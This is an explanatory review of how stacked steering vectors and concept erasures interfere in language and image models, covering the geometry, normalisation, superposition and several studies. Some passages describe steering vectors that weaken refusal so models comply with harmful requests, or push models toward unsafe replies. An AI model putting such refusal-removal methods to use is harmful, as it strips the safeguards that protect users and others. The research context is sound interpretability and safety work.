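# Interference when many steering vectors or concept erasures are applied at once

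## What is being stacked, and how damage is measured

Steering vectors and concept erasure are two ways to change what a trained generative model produces without retraining it from scratch. A steering vector is a direction that an engineer adds to or subtracts from a model's internal activations while it runs, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, such as flattery in a chatbot. Concept erasure is a change to a model's weights or activations meant to stop it from producing a chosen concept, such as one painter's style in an image generator. Researchers usually test these interventions one at a time, but when applied together they can alter each other's effects or harm abilities that nobody meant to change. Both of these problems are called interference. The interaction term is the difference between the interventions' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects.

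The demand for many interventions at once is easiest to see in text-to-image models. Because they are trained on web-scale collections, these models can reproduce copyrighted styles, recognisable people and explicit images (*VisualErase*, 2026). By 2023 users had found more than 1,800 artists whose styles such models could imitate. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) therefore edited one model to remove 100 artistic styles, even out the race and gender of the people drawn for 35 professions, and tone down sexual content. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove 100 celebrities.

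Cleaning the training data instead takes a lot of compute and works poorly. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, used 150,000 GPU-hours to train version 2.0 on filtered images. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 risky prompts through it and counted 417 images with exposed body parts, against 796 for version 1.4. Filtering the output takes less compute, but anyone with the code can turn the filter off.

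The lists of desired traits are shorter for language models. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who may want replies that are both cautious and concise. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, worked with five traits: agreeableness, short-sightedness about rewards, wealth seeking, political sycophancy and opposition to immigration. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) uses warmth and sycophancy, which are hard to separate, as its motivating example.

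### Concepts as directions

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the small open model used in much of the early steering work, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes a result from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds the result to it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and how far a vector extends along that direction gives the strength of the concept. The classic example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

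The linear representation hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the latitude of places among the concepts that researchers have found as directions. But days of the week lie on a circle, and numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. Whether a concept appears linear can also depend on how one defines it. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear readouts told black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity means little unless one specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data.

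Cosine similarity measures the overlap of two directions. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 if they are opposed. If two directions are orthogonal, moving along one leaves the reading on the other unchanged. Otherwise they are entangled, and even a single steering vector has side effects. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites the finding that steering a model toward positive sentiment also makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Such entanglement can start in the data. When researchers made the vectors for warmth and sycophancy orthogonal, the region for "warm and not sycophantic" still held hardly any training examples. They suspect that some texts written to show one trait showed both.

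### Making a steering vector, and two ways to use it

The standard recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ in the target behaviour and in little else. One of Braun's examples is a question that offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The two texts in the pair are identical except for the final letter, which picks the immediate money in one and the delayed money in the other. The model processes both, and the researcher records the residual stream at that letter, at one chosen layer. Over N such pairs the steering vector is

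s = (1/N) Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)],

where x is the question, y⁺ the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ the answer that does not, and a the recorded activation. This equals the average activation on the positive texts minus the average on the negative ones. Whatever the two halves of each pair share tends to cancel. Braun used 250 pairs and layer 13 of 32.

During use, the engineer replaces the activation a with a + λs at each token, where s is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. A negative λ weakens the behaviour. The obvious way to stack K vectors is to add them all, which gives a + λ₁s₁ + … + λ_K s_K, with a separate strength for each vector.

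Even a single steering vector can be unreliable. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 behaviours and found that steering moved about a third of all test samples the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual contrastive pairs pointed in roughly the same direction as their average. A study of stacking therefore needs to test each vector alone for comparison. For example, the sycophancy vector of van der Weij and colleagues had almost no effect alone, so its failure in combination is not evidence of interference.

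Projection is the other way to use a direction. In place of a fixed push, it deletes whatever component the activation has along the unit vector v̂:

h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂.

Suppose two activations have components 3 and 0 along v̂. Subtracting 3v̂ from both leaves 0 and −3, which gives the second activation a large negative component even though it had no trace of the concept. Projecting out v̂ leaves 0 in both cases. Projection has no strength to tune, and it doesn't change activations that have no component along v̂, but it cannot strengthen a behaviour.

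Later layers can write the deleted component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and projected it out at all 80 layers. It also projected out a random direction as a control, which helps separate the effect of losing the concept from the effect of disturbing the model at all.

Addition and projection are more similar than they seem. Ghasemi and colleagues build on an earlier method, Angular Steering, that treats both as rotations. Projection rotates the activation until it is at 90 degrees to the concept, and addition resembles a small rotation if the activation's length stays fixed. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering in erasure mode is the smallest change that removes all linear correlation with a concept. The proof assumes activations with zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlation between dimensions,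 conditions that activations in a real model seldom meet.

### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token. A denoising network takes these vectors and a compressed form of the noisy image, and predicts which part of the image is noise. The sampler removes some of that noise and repeats the step, 50 times in Lu and colleagues' experiments. A decoder then expands the compressed result into an image.

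The prompt enters the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. There, each region of the unfinished image yields a query vector q, and each text vector c yields a key k = W_k c and a value v = W_v c, where W_k and W_v are matrices of learned weights. The match between query and key decides how much attention a region pays to a word:

A = softmax(q kᵀ / √d),

with d a scaling constant. The layer then passes on the values, weighted by A. Roughly speaking, keys settle where in the picture a word acts, and values settle what it contributes.

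This makes W_k and W_v the natural matrices to edit. If the vector for an artist's name yields the keys and values of a blander word, the effect is the same as if the prompt had used the blander word. In their 2023 paper on erasing single concepts, Gandikota and colleagues retrained only the cross-attention layers to erase Van Gogh's style. The style disappeared when the prompt named him, and other artists' styles stayed nearly intact. Retraining the remaining layers also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other styles. They preferred this broader effect for nudity, because a model can produce nudity from prompts that never mention it.

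Even a targeted erasure can leave some of the concept behind, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens, and the tokens around a concept's name also carry information about it. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

An eraser of this type needs three lists. The erase set holds the concepts to remove, and the retain set holds the concepts the method must explicitly protect. The third list gives each erased concept an anchor, which is a generic replacement such as "person" for a celebrity or, in the work of Gandikota and colleagues on unified editing, "art" for a named artist. Gandikota and colleagues looked for new matrices that send every member of the erase set to its anchor's old output and every member of the retain set to its own old output. A formula can solve this problem without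 training, which makes it a closed-form edit. Mapping a target to an anchor is older than that paper, and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) traces it to a method called Concept Ablation.

### Suppression, neighbours and general ability

A study of stacked interventions has to report their effects on the targeted concepts, on similar concepts that weren't targeted, and on the model's other abilities. These three effects can differ widely.

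For celebrities, Lu and colleagues measured the first two by having the edited model draw 100 people from the erase set and 100 others whom users would want to keep, then running a face-recognition program on the portraits. With the unedited model, the program recognized 96% of the first group and 94% of the second. A good erasure method lowers the first figure toward zero and leaves the second unchanged. The second group included some deliberately difficult cases, such as Bill Murray, who shares a first name with the erased Bill Clinton. For everyday objects, the researchers also prompted with three synonyms of each erased word, to catch a model that had forgotten only the word and not the concept.

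A protected concept that survives an edit is weaker evidence of limited damage than an unprotected one, because the method is designed to preserve protected concepts. Gandikota and colleagues therefore also tested their unified edits on artists they had neither erased nor protected.

General image quality usually comes down to two numbers, which researchers compute on images drawn from thousands of captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The CLIP score relies on a network that maps pictures and texts into one space. It is the cosine similarity between an image and its prompt, commonly multiplied by 100. FID compares two whole sets of images. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a feature vector, and the measure compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets:

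FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Higher CLIP scores and lower FIDs are better. In Lu and colleagues' tests on 30,000 captions, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a CLIP score of 31.34 and an FID of 14.04.

Small changes in FID or CLIP score are weak evidence of damage or improvement. After Lu and colleagues erased explicit content, FID improved to 13.42 but the CLIP score fell to 29.41. They saw no consistent trend in such shifts and accepted any value within a reasonable range. Both metrics can also miss real changes. Gandikota and colleagues added LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, and compared pictures that the edited and original models made from the same prompt and starting noise. After they erased 50 artists, the pictures still fitted their captions, with a CLIP score of 31.22 against the original model's 31.32. But LPIPS had risen from 0.05 after one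 erased artist to 0.22, so the pictures looked less like the original model's.

Language-model studies use other measures. Van der Weij and colleagues counted the share of two-choice questions on which the model picked the answer that fits the behaviour. For general ability, they used next-token accuracy, the fraction of positions in ordinary text where the model gives the actual next token the highest probability. A vector meant to reduce coding skill lowered this accuracy by 10% on code and by about 3% on other text.

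Ghasemi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-Mini, grade each reply from 0 to 10 for every targeted trait and from 0 to 100 for coherence. They also ran six standard ability tests. Because an average over traits can hide a decline in one trait behind a rise in another, they also report a "geometric gain", which is positive only if every targeted trait improves. In their main experiments, the judge graded no traits other than the targeted ones, so there was no equivalent of the 100 celebrities that erasure should leave intact. If steering a model to be cautious and concise also made it cold, the coherence grades and ability tests might not reveal the change.

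Suppression by itself is the easiest of these results to fake. Take two models after an attempt to erase 100 celebrities:

- Model A draws a grey square for every prompt: 0% of erased celebrities recognised, 0% of retained ones.
- Model B draws normal portraits: 4% of erased celebrities recognised, 85% of retained ones.

Model A has a perfect suppression score and is useless. Van der Weij and colleagues call this a "silly solution" to the problem of removing a skill, but milder versions turn up in real experiments. Model B's figures are, after rounding, those of the full method of Lu and colleagues. In one stripped-down variant they trained a separate adapter (a small add-on to the weights) for each celebrity and merged all 100 with a plain weighted sum. Recognition of the erased celebrities fell to 0.08%, far better than the full method's 4.31%. Recognition of the retained ones fell to 32%.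 To keep such a model from winning, they rank methods by a harmonic mean,

H = 2 / [1/(1 − erased accuracy) + 1/(retained accuracy)],

which is low whenever either part is low. The full method gets 90%, the variant 49% and the grey square zero.

Damage is harder to spot in a language model. On a balanced two-choice test, a broken model that always answers "A" matches the target behaviour half the time. If the unsteered model showed the behaviour in 80% of its answers, the drop to 50% looks like a successful reduction. When van der Weij and colleagues searched for the best strength for each vector on its own, they therefore excluded any setting at which one answer made up more than 95% of the output or more than 5% of replies were not valid answers.

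## Why effects add, cancel or amplify

To find out whether two interventions, A and B, interfere, a researcher has to run the same model four times: with neither, with A alone, with B alone and with both. If f is the measured quantity, such as the share of flattering answers, the interaction term is

f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

Statisticians use the same contrast for factorial trials, in which some patients get one drug, some get another, some get both and some get neither (*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, 2026). If the contrast is zero, the effects are additive, meaning B shifts f by the same amount whether or not A is applied.

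*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* reports results for a vector against sycophancy and a vector for warmth, with neither applied, each alone, and both together. The unsteered model chose the warm answer 61.5% of the time. The anti-sycophancy vector cut this to 26.5%, the warmth vector raised it to 66.0%, and the two together gave 30.0%. The interaction term is 30.0 − 26.5 − 66.0 + 61.5 = −1.0 points, so the effects on warmth were almost exactly additive. Warmth still fell sharply with both vectors because the anti-sycophancy vector alone lowered it by 35 points. The sycophancy rate was 85.0% without steering, 46.0% with the anti-sycophancy vector, 84.5% with the warmth vector, and 51.5% with both. The interaction term here is +6 points, so adding the warmth vector undid a little of the reduction.

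A stack of steering vectors can do damage even when the interaction term is near zero. If 25 vectors each lower the score on some unrelated ability by 2 points, together they lower it by 50 points without interacting.

Whether effects add also depends on the scale used to measure them. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) discusses two drugs whose effects, measured as fractions, can't total more than 1. Its baseline multiplies the surviving fractions instead, which is equivalent to adding on a logarithmic scale. The same limit applies to erasure. If each edit leaves 90% of the retained celebrities recognisable, adding the losses from two edits gives a prediction of 80%, while multiplying the surviving fractions gives 81%, a difference few experiments could detect. For 25 edits, the predictions are −150% and 7%.

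Whether effects appear to add can depend just as much on the choice of measure. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models adapt to cues about the user. The interaction term was close to zero, but on a separate measure of how far behaviour moved from neutral, two cues together produced only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate shifts.

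With 25 interventions there are 300 pairs and more than 33 million possible combinations, which is too many to test. Researchers can instead test a sample of combinations, fit one effect per intervention, and measure how far each combination's result is from the sum of its fitted effects. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does this for personas with six attributes, and includes all six in the fit so that an effect of one attribute isn't mistaken for an interaction between two others. Estimates of interactions are also noisier than estimates of single effects. The interaction formula combines four measured averages instead of two, which doubles the variance if the runs are equally noisy.

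### Adding overlapping vectors

Geometry gives part of the answer before anyone runs the model. Take k steering vectors of equal strength s, and let ρ be the mean cosine similarity over all pairs. The squared length of their sum has k terms in which a vector meets itself, each worth s², and k(k − 1) terms in which it meets another, worth s²ρ on average. The length of the sum is therefore

s √(k + k(k − 1)ρ).

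The sum of 25 orthogonal vectors, each of length s, has length 5s. With a mean cosine ρ of only 0.2, the length is about 12s. Once (k − 1)ρ exceeds 1, overlap contributes more than the vectors themselves, and the length grows almost in proportion to k. For ρ = 0.2, this happens at the seventh vector. Slight negative overlap can cancel a long stack completely. For 25 vectors, a mean cosine of about −0.04 is enough, whereas two vectors must point in opposite directions.

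The total length matters for damage, but the intended behaviours depend on the push along each vector's own direction. This push is s × (1 + the sum of the vector's cosines with the others). Ghasemi and colleagues measured these cosines for conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. "Concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so if an engineer adds both at equal strength, each keeps 55% of its push. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of +0.46, so each gets 146%. In the stack of 25 with a mean cosine of 0.2, the average push is 580% of what the engineer set.

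When two opposed vectors differ in length, the shorter one loses a larger share of its effect. In the same model, the longest of Ghasemi and colleagues' personality vectors was 2.8 times the length of the shortest at layer 7. If two vectors differed that much and had the cosine of "concise" and "expert", the longer would keep 84% of the push it has alone, while the shorter would end up at −26%, moving the model away from the behaviour it was meant to strengthen. Rescaling all vectors to the same length prevents this failure but doesn't change the cosines. A single table of cosines also doesn't describe the whole model, because the same pair of tones could be nearly orthogonal at one depth and strongly opposed at another.

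Averaging the vectors instead of summing them limits the length of the combined vector, but each of four orthogonal vectors is then applied at only a quarter of its strength. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined up to four writing styles by averaging and by other methods. They found that the styles became weaker as they added vectors, whichever method they used.

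The cosine between two vectors explains only part of how their effects combine in a real model. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* measured how much the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers changed as the strength of a second vector varied. With a power-seeking vector, whose cosine with the wealth vector was 0.73, the preference changed by 0.78 (in units of the model's raw answer scores). With a short-sightedness vector, whose cosine was 0.028, it changed by 0.57. The cosine was 26 times smaller, but the change was only about a quarter smaller. The second vectors may have differed in how strongly they affect the model, but such a large mismatch suggests that overlap wasn't the main cause of the change.

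### Orthogonal vectors compete for a fixed length

Normalisation is one possible cause of interference. Before each layer's main computations, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector x of D numbers by |x|/√D. *Chaos in reason* (2026) derives that if something has already made x longer, this step shrinks every other change to x by the same factor.

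Suppose the hidden state has length 10 and the engineer adds k vectors of strength 4, all orthogonal to it and to each other. The new length is √(100 + 16k). After normalisation to length 1, the components are:

| Vectors added | Each vector | Original content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

So each of the 25 behaviours gets about half the push it would have had alone, even though no two vectors overlap, and the content the model was processing also loses half its weight. A strength of 4 on an activation of length 10 is realistic, since *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tries strengths from zero up to the full length of the activation.

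Raising the strength doesn't solve the problem, because k equal orthogonal vectors can't each exceed 1/√k of the normalised state. Seven vectors could each reach 0.37, but only at strength 20, with the original content down to 0.19. Eight could not reach 0.37 at any strength. If the 25 vectors overlap with a mean cosine of 0.2, the reading along each direction rises to 0.47, but mostly because the other 24 vectors also contribute to it, and the original content falls to 0.20.

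Shrinking the steered state back to its old length doesn't help either, because it leaves the proportions of its components unchanged. Those proportions determine the state's direction, which appears to matter more than its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) concludes from tests on seven models that concepts lie mainly in the direction of the hidden state.

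Normalisation measurably affects steering in trained models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors at layers 23 and 24 of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those at neighbouring layers. When the researchers inserted the layer-24 vector just after the next layer's normalisation step instead of before it, most of the gap disappeared.

Deleting part of the state has the reverse effect, because normalisation scales up the shorter state that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) switched off single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The change in normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Deleting several directions should therefore make everything that remains grow a little. However, these experiments altered one thing at a time, so the halving in the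 table is a calculation that nobody has confirmed with 25 real vectors.

### Deleting several directions

At a given layer, the order of additions doesn't matter, but the order of projections does if the directions overlap. For example, suppose an activation is (5, 5) and the directions are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Removing a leaves (0, 5). Removing b from that leaves (−2.4, 1.8), which has no component along b but a component of −2.4 along a. The second removal has put back about half of what the first took out, with the sign reversed. In the opposite order, the result is (0, −0.6), which has no component along a but a component of −0.48 along b.

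Each repetition of the two deletions multiplies the residue by the squared cosine between the two directions. That factor is 0.36 here. The vectors for power seeking and for coordination with other AIs in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* had a cosine of 0.87, so the factor for them is 0.76.

The residue disappears if the engineer removes the whole span of the directions, meaning everything that a combination of them can reach. With Q a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors covering that span, the operation is

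h ← h − QQᵀh.

In the example, this deletes the entire plane, whichever direction comes first. That includes the direction in which a and b differ, and if the two concepts are very similar, this difference may hold information that has little to do with either.

Each independent direction erased removes one dimension. Erasing 25 removes 0.6% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 2-7B's residual stream, and erasing 1,000 removes 24%. The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have only 768 dimensions, so erasing 100 directions removes 13% and erasing 768 removes them all. An activation spread evenly over all dimensions would lose the same fraction of its squared length. Real activations are uneven, and the loss could be much larger if the model uses the erased directions heavily.

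Order also matters when a method sets components to chosen values instead of deleting them, as *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* does. Varying the coordination setting moved the power-seeking score by 0.14 when the researchers set power seeking last and by 1.49 when they set it first. When they solved for both settings at once in their shared span, the score moved by 1.11 in either order, so the joint method removed the dependence on order but not the interference. Ghasemi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with rotations, where the last trait dominated.

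Order can matter even when directions don't overlap if the interventions are at different layers, because the layers in between transform the result. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) applied two directions related to moral reasoning at layers 5 and 10, then swapped their order. The outputs differed by 0.72 on average, compared with 0.92 for pairs of random directions. Random directions in such a large space are almost orthogonal, so overlap can't explain why their order matters. The paper interprets the lower figure as evidence that its two directions work independently, but this evidence is weak because the figure is only at the 8th percentile of the random pairs.

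### Where overlap comes from

Some overlap is unavoidable, because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks that had to compress their inputs and then rebuild them. When each input feature was zero most of the time, a network with two dimensions stored five features, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The price is cross-talk. If feature j has value fⱼ and a unit direction, the reading along the direction of feature i is

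fᵢ + Σ cos(i, j) fⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other features.

When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, this crowding forces some of their directions to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the Welch bound, by which at least one pair among d directions in m dimensions must have an absolute cosine of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). For 4,096 dimensions, this bound never exceeds 0.016, however many concepts the model stores. The cosine of 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic" is about thirty times that, so crowding alone does not force it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes such structural overlap from incidental overlap. The days of the week, for example, may share dimensions because the model has to represent their order.

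The difference matters because side effects grow with the square of the overlap. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove an upper bound on the side effects of changing one feature. The part of the bound due to the change is proportional to the squared size of the change times the sum of the feature's squared cosines with all other features. A single neighbour at 0.46 adds as much to that sum as more than 800 neighbours at 0.016. They also trained a small language model around a set of almost orthogonal features, and found that swapping one feature for another, such as one first name for another, disturbed its arithmetic reasoning less. The bound assumes that outputs depend on the features in a simple way, so it can indicate which factors matter but can't predict the side effects in a particular model.

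Superposition works because most concepts are absent most of the time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes the interference that arises when only one of two features is present from the interference that arises when both are. If two independent features each appear on 1% of tokens, they appear together on only 0.01%. A network can handle that case badly with little effect on its overall performance, and in small trained networks, features that seldom occur together do tend to have overlapping representations. Adding 25 steering vectors at every token makes many features present together on every token, so interference that is normally rare becomes constant.

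Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If one feature is active, the other two get negative readings, which a ReLU (an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes, so the network recovers the feature perfectly. If all three are equally active, the vectors sum to zero and no later computation can distinguish the result from an empty input. They also review a proof that the width needed for a single linear readout grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once, so going from 5 to 25 active features takes roughly 25 times the width. The proof covers the worst combination of features, and typical combinations may need less width.

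Zhou (2026) argues in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* that the ReLU can also make interference worse. Random cross-talk is positive as often as negative, so it averages zero. A ReLU keeps only the positive half, so cross-talk with a standard deviation of 1 then averages 0.4. If 25 independent vectors raise the standard deviation fivefold, the average rises to 2. Zhou also claims that this drift leads to a sudden collapse at some number of features, but the argument relies partly on heuristic steps and on random directions. The supporting test used features from CLEVR, a dataset of images of simple shapes, rather than a steered language model.

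### Interactions that no cosine predicts

A cosine measures the angle between two directions at one point in the network. The angle may be very different in later layers, because multiplying by a weight matrix changes angles. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if the next layer doubles the first coordinate, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that even at a single point, the angle gives only the sign of an interaction and its potential size. The actual size depends on how often the two concepts are active together, and how strongly.

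Attention creates interactions of its own. The match between a query q and a key k is a product, so if A changes the query by Δq and B changes the key by Δk, the new match is

(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) = q · k + Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk.

The last term is the interaction term. It appears only when both interventions are on, and its size depends on the query and key weights, so two orthogonal steering vectors can still produce a large interaction.

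The softmax then turns matches into attention weights that sum to 1. If ten words match equally, each gets a weight of 0.10. If either A or B alone raises one word's match by 1, that word's weight rises to 0.23. Applying both raises it to 0.45. This gain of 0.35 is larger than the sum of the separate gains, 0.26, so the interventions amplify each other. If each intervention instead raises the match by 4, either alone brings the weight to 0.86 and both together bring it to nearly 1.00, so the combined gain is far smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

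A and B also compete when they raise the match of different words. If A raises one word's match by 4 and B raises another's by 4, each word gets an attention weight of 0.86 when only one of the two is applied, but 0.47 when both are. Cross-attention in image models uses the same softmax, so this applies to prompts as well.

Finally, later layers can compensate for changes made in earlier ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer of a language model at a time during factual recall and found that another layer downstream partly compensated. Most of these changes affected only a few later layers. If a concept has a backup of this kind, deleting either the main source or the backup alone may have little effect because the other can still supply the concept. Deleting both could then have a much larger effect than the sum of the two separate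 effects, which testing each deletion alone would not reveal.

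## Steering several behaviours in a language model: one summed vector or several layers

An engineer with several steering vectors can sum them and add the result at a single layer, or add each vector at a different layer. Van der Weij and colleagues tried both in 2024, and later papers still cite their result as a reason to use separate layers. Their experiment was small and used only one model, and newer studies only partly support its result.

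### Five behaviours in Llama 2

The researchers had about 1,000 two-choice questions for each of five behaviours. They used 500 to make each vector, 200 to choose its settings and the rest to test it. Of the eight layers they tried in Llama 2-7B-Chat, layers 10 and 15 worked best. At layer 15, every vector except the one for sycophancy could increase or decrease its behaviour when applied alone.

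They then merged the five vectors in eight ways. They either multiplied each vector by the strength that had worked best for it alone or left it unscaled, took either the sum or the mean, and either added or subtracted the result. Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction. No merged vector had much effect on wealth seeking. Adding the merged vector tended to lower opposition to immigration and subtracting it tended to raise it, the reverse of what was intended. Adding the sum of the scaled vectors increased short-sightedness more than the single vector did, but subtracting such a sum also left the model more short-sighted than it was without steering. Some merged vectors made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

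Part of this weakness arises simply because half of the eight mixtures were means, and averaging dilutes each vector. Dilution can't explain the backward effects, so they are better evidence of interference. But even these could occur without any interaction between the vectors. If the wealth-seeking vector alone makes the model friendlier to immigration, simply adding its effect could reverse the intended one. Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't report what each vector does to the other four behaviours.

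For the second approach, the researchers added the vector for short-sightedness at layer 11, wealth seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and opposition to immigration at 15. They applied all five at the same strength, which they varied from −2 to 2. Short-sightedness and wealth seeking changed about as much as when each was steered alone, although the researchers had expected the layers to interfere, because the vector at layer 12 is added to activations that the vector at layer 11 has already changed. The effect on opposition to immigration was weaker and appeared only at low strengths, while agreeableness changed in the wrong direction at low strengths. Next-token accuracy fell by only a couple of percentage points at strengths of −1 and +1. At higher strengths, the behaviour scores drifted towards 50% as the model began to give the same answer to every question.

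This comparison is uneven in both directions. Each merged vector had one fixed strength, while the spread vectors had 81 settings, so a reader can pick a good one. But a shared strength can't suit all five vectors. At layer 15, the best strength for adding a vector alone was 0.5 for agreeableness and 2 for short-sightedness, so a shared strength of 1 is twice the best value for agreeableness and half the best value for short-sightedness. Van der Weij and colleagues expected separate strengths to do better.

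### Language, conciseness and refusal in four newer models

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, chose a layer and a strength for each vector. They steered three attributes: the language of the reply, conciseness, and weakened refusal, so that the model complies with harmful requests it would normally turn down. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion), trying four layers and five strengths for each attribute. Language steering worked best at the earliest of the four layers, and the other two attributes worked best at the second. In the smaller Llama, these were layers 6 and 14. They also scaled all vectors to the same length before applying the strengths.

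A reply counted as a success for language if a classifier was more than 95% confident that it was in the target language. Conciseness was the fraction by which the reply was shorter than a baseline reply. One model rated compliance with harmful requests, and another rated whether the text was relevant and coherent. Kang and colleagues combined these scores with a harmonic mean, then compared the result with the same model's score when they asked for the attributes in the prompt instead of steering.

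Combining the language vector with the one that weakens refusal beat prompting on average in all four models, by the widest margin in the larger Llama. Combining the language and conciseness vectors generally did worse than prompting, and results varied more from one language to another. This pair did worst in the smaller Llama and best in the smaller Qwen. All three vectors together beat prompting in every model, but results varied more between languages than with either pair.

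These results are weaker evidence about interference than they seem, because the prompting baselines are not equally hard to beat. A model trained to be safe tends to refuse harmful requests whatever the prompt asks, and Kang and colleagues mention that their prompted models refused frequently. Refusals sharply lower the harmonic mean, so a model with perfect scores for language and relevance but only 0.1 for compliance gets 0.25 overall. A request for a short answer in German, by contrast, is easy to follow. One pair of vectors could therefore beat prompting and the other lose to it even if both pairs interfered equally.

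The conciseness score in the three-way test is also flawed because, for all four models, the researchers measured length against replies that the smaller Llama had written under the language and refusal vectors. A model that naturally writes less than that Llama would look more concise even if its conciseness vector had no effect.

### Is orthogonality the reason?

Kang and colleagues conjecture that steering vectors combine well when they are close to orthogonal. The vectors for their three attributes had cosine similarities near zero in almost every layer. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers, and that pair also did worse. They found a similar pattern in the larger Qwen, where adding the refusal vector to language steering lowered the score only for German and Russian, whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector in late layers.

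This is weak support because three attributes allow only three pairings, the cosines differ little between them, and the researchers tested only two of the pairs. The overlap that supports the claim is in late layers, but they added all their vectors in the first half of the network. The comparison for German and Russian is also between a harmonic mean of two scores and a harmonic mean of three.

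Token counts may also explain the weaker pair. The overlap between language and conciseness was larger for languages that the model splits into more tokens. Since the conciseness score counts tokens, a reply in such a language can lose points for length even if it has no more content than the English one. That would make results vary between languages even without interference inside the model.

The study also does not establish that using separate layers made the stacks work. The vectors for refusal and conciseness shared a layer in all four models, so the three-way stack was partly a sum, and it still beat prompting. However, that is the only pair Kang and colleagues did not test alone. They also did not test all the vectors at one layer, or clearly overlapping vectors at different layers, so either near-orthogonality or spreading the vectors across layers could explain the successes.

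### Two behaviours at a time

Three studies from 2024 combined pairs of behaviours with more success than van der Weij and colleagues had with five. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, added each vector at the layer where it worked best, because merging vectors had failed in the earlier work. In the small model Phi-3, they combined output format with length, and lowercase text with avoiding a given word. The model got better at following both instructions in each pair. A program can check these outcomes without relying on another model's judgement. But the pairs were easy to combine, since a reply can be both short and correctly formatted, and the researchers expected more trouble with instructions that conflict.

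In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) added every vector at every attention head in every layer of Mistral 7B, another small model, rather than merging the vectors at one layer or giving each its own. They steered towards a target language together with either unsafe or informal replies, and most versions of the method produced both properties. The steering only slightly raised perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a low value suggests fluent writing. When they instead put examples with both properties into the prompt, the replies were in the target language but mostly lacked the other property.

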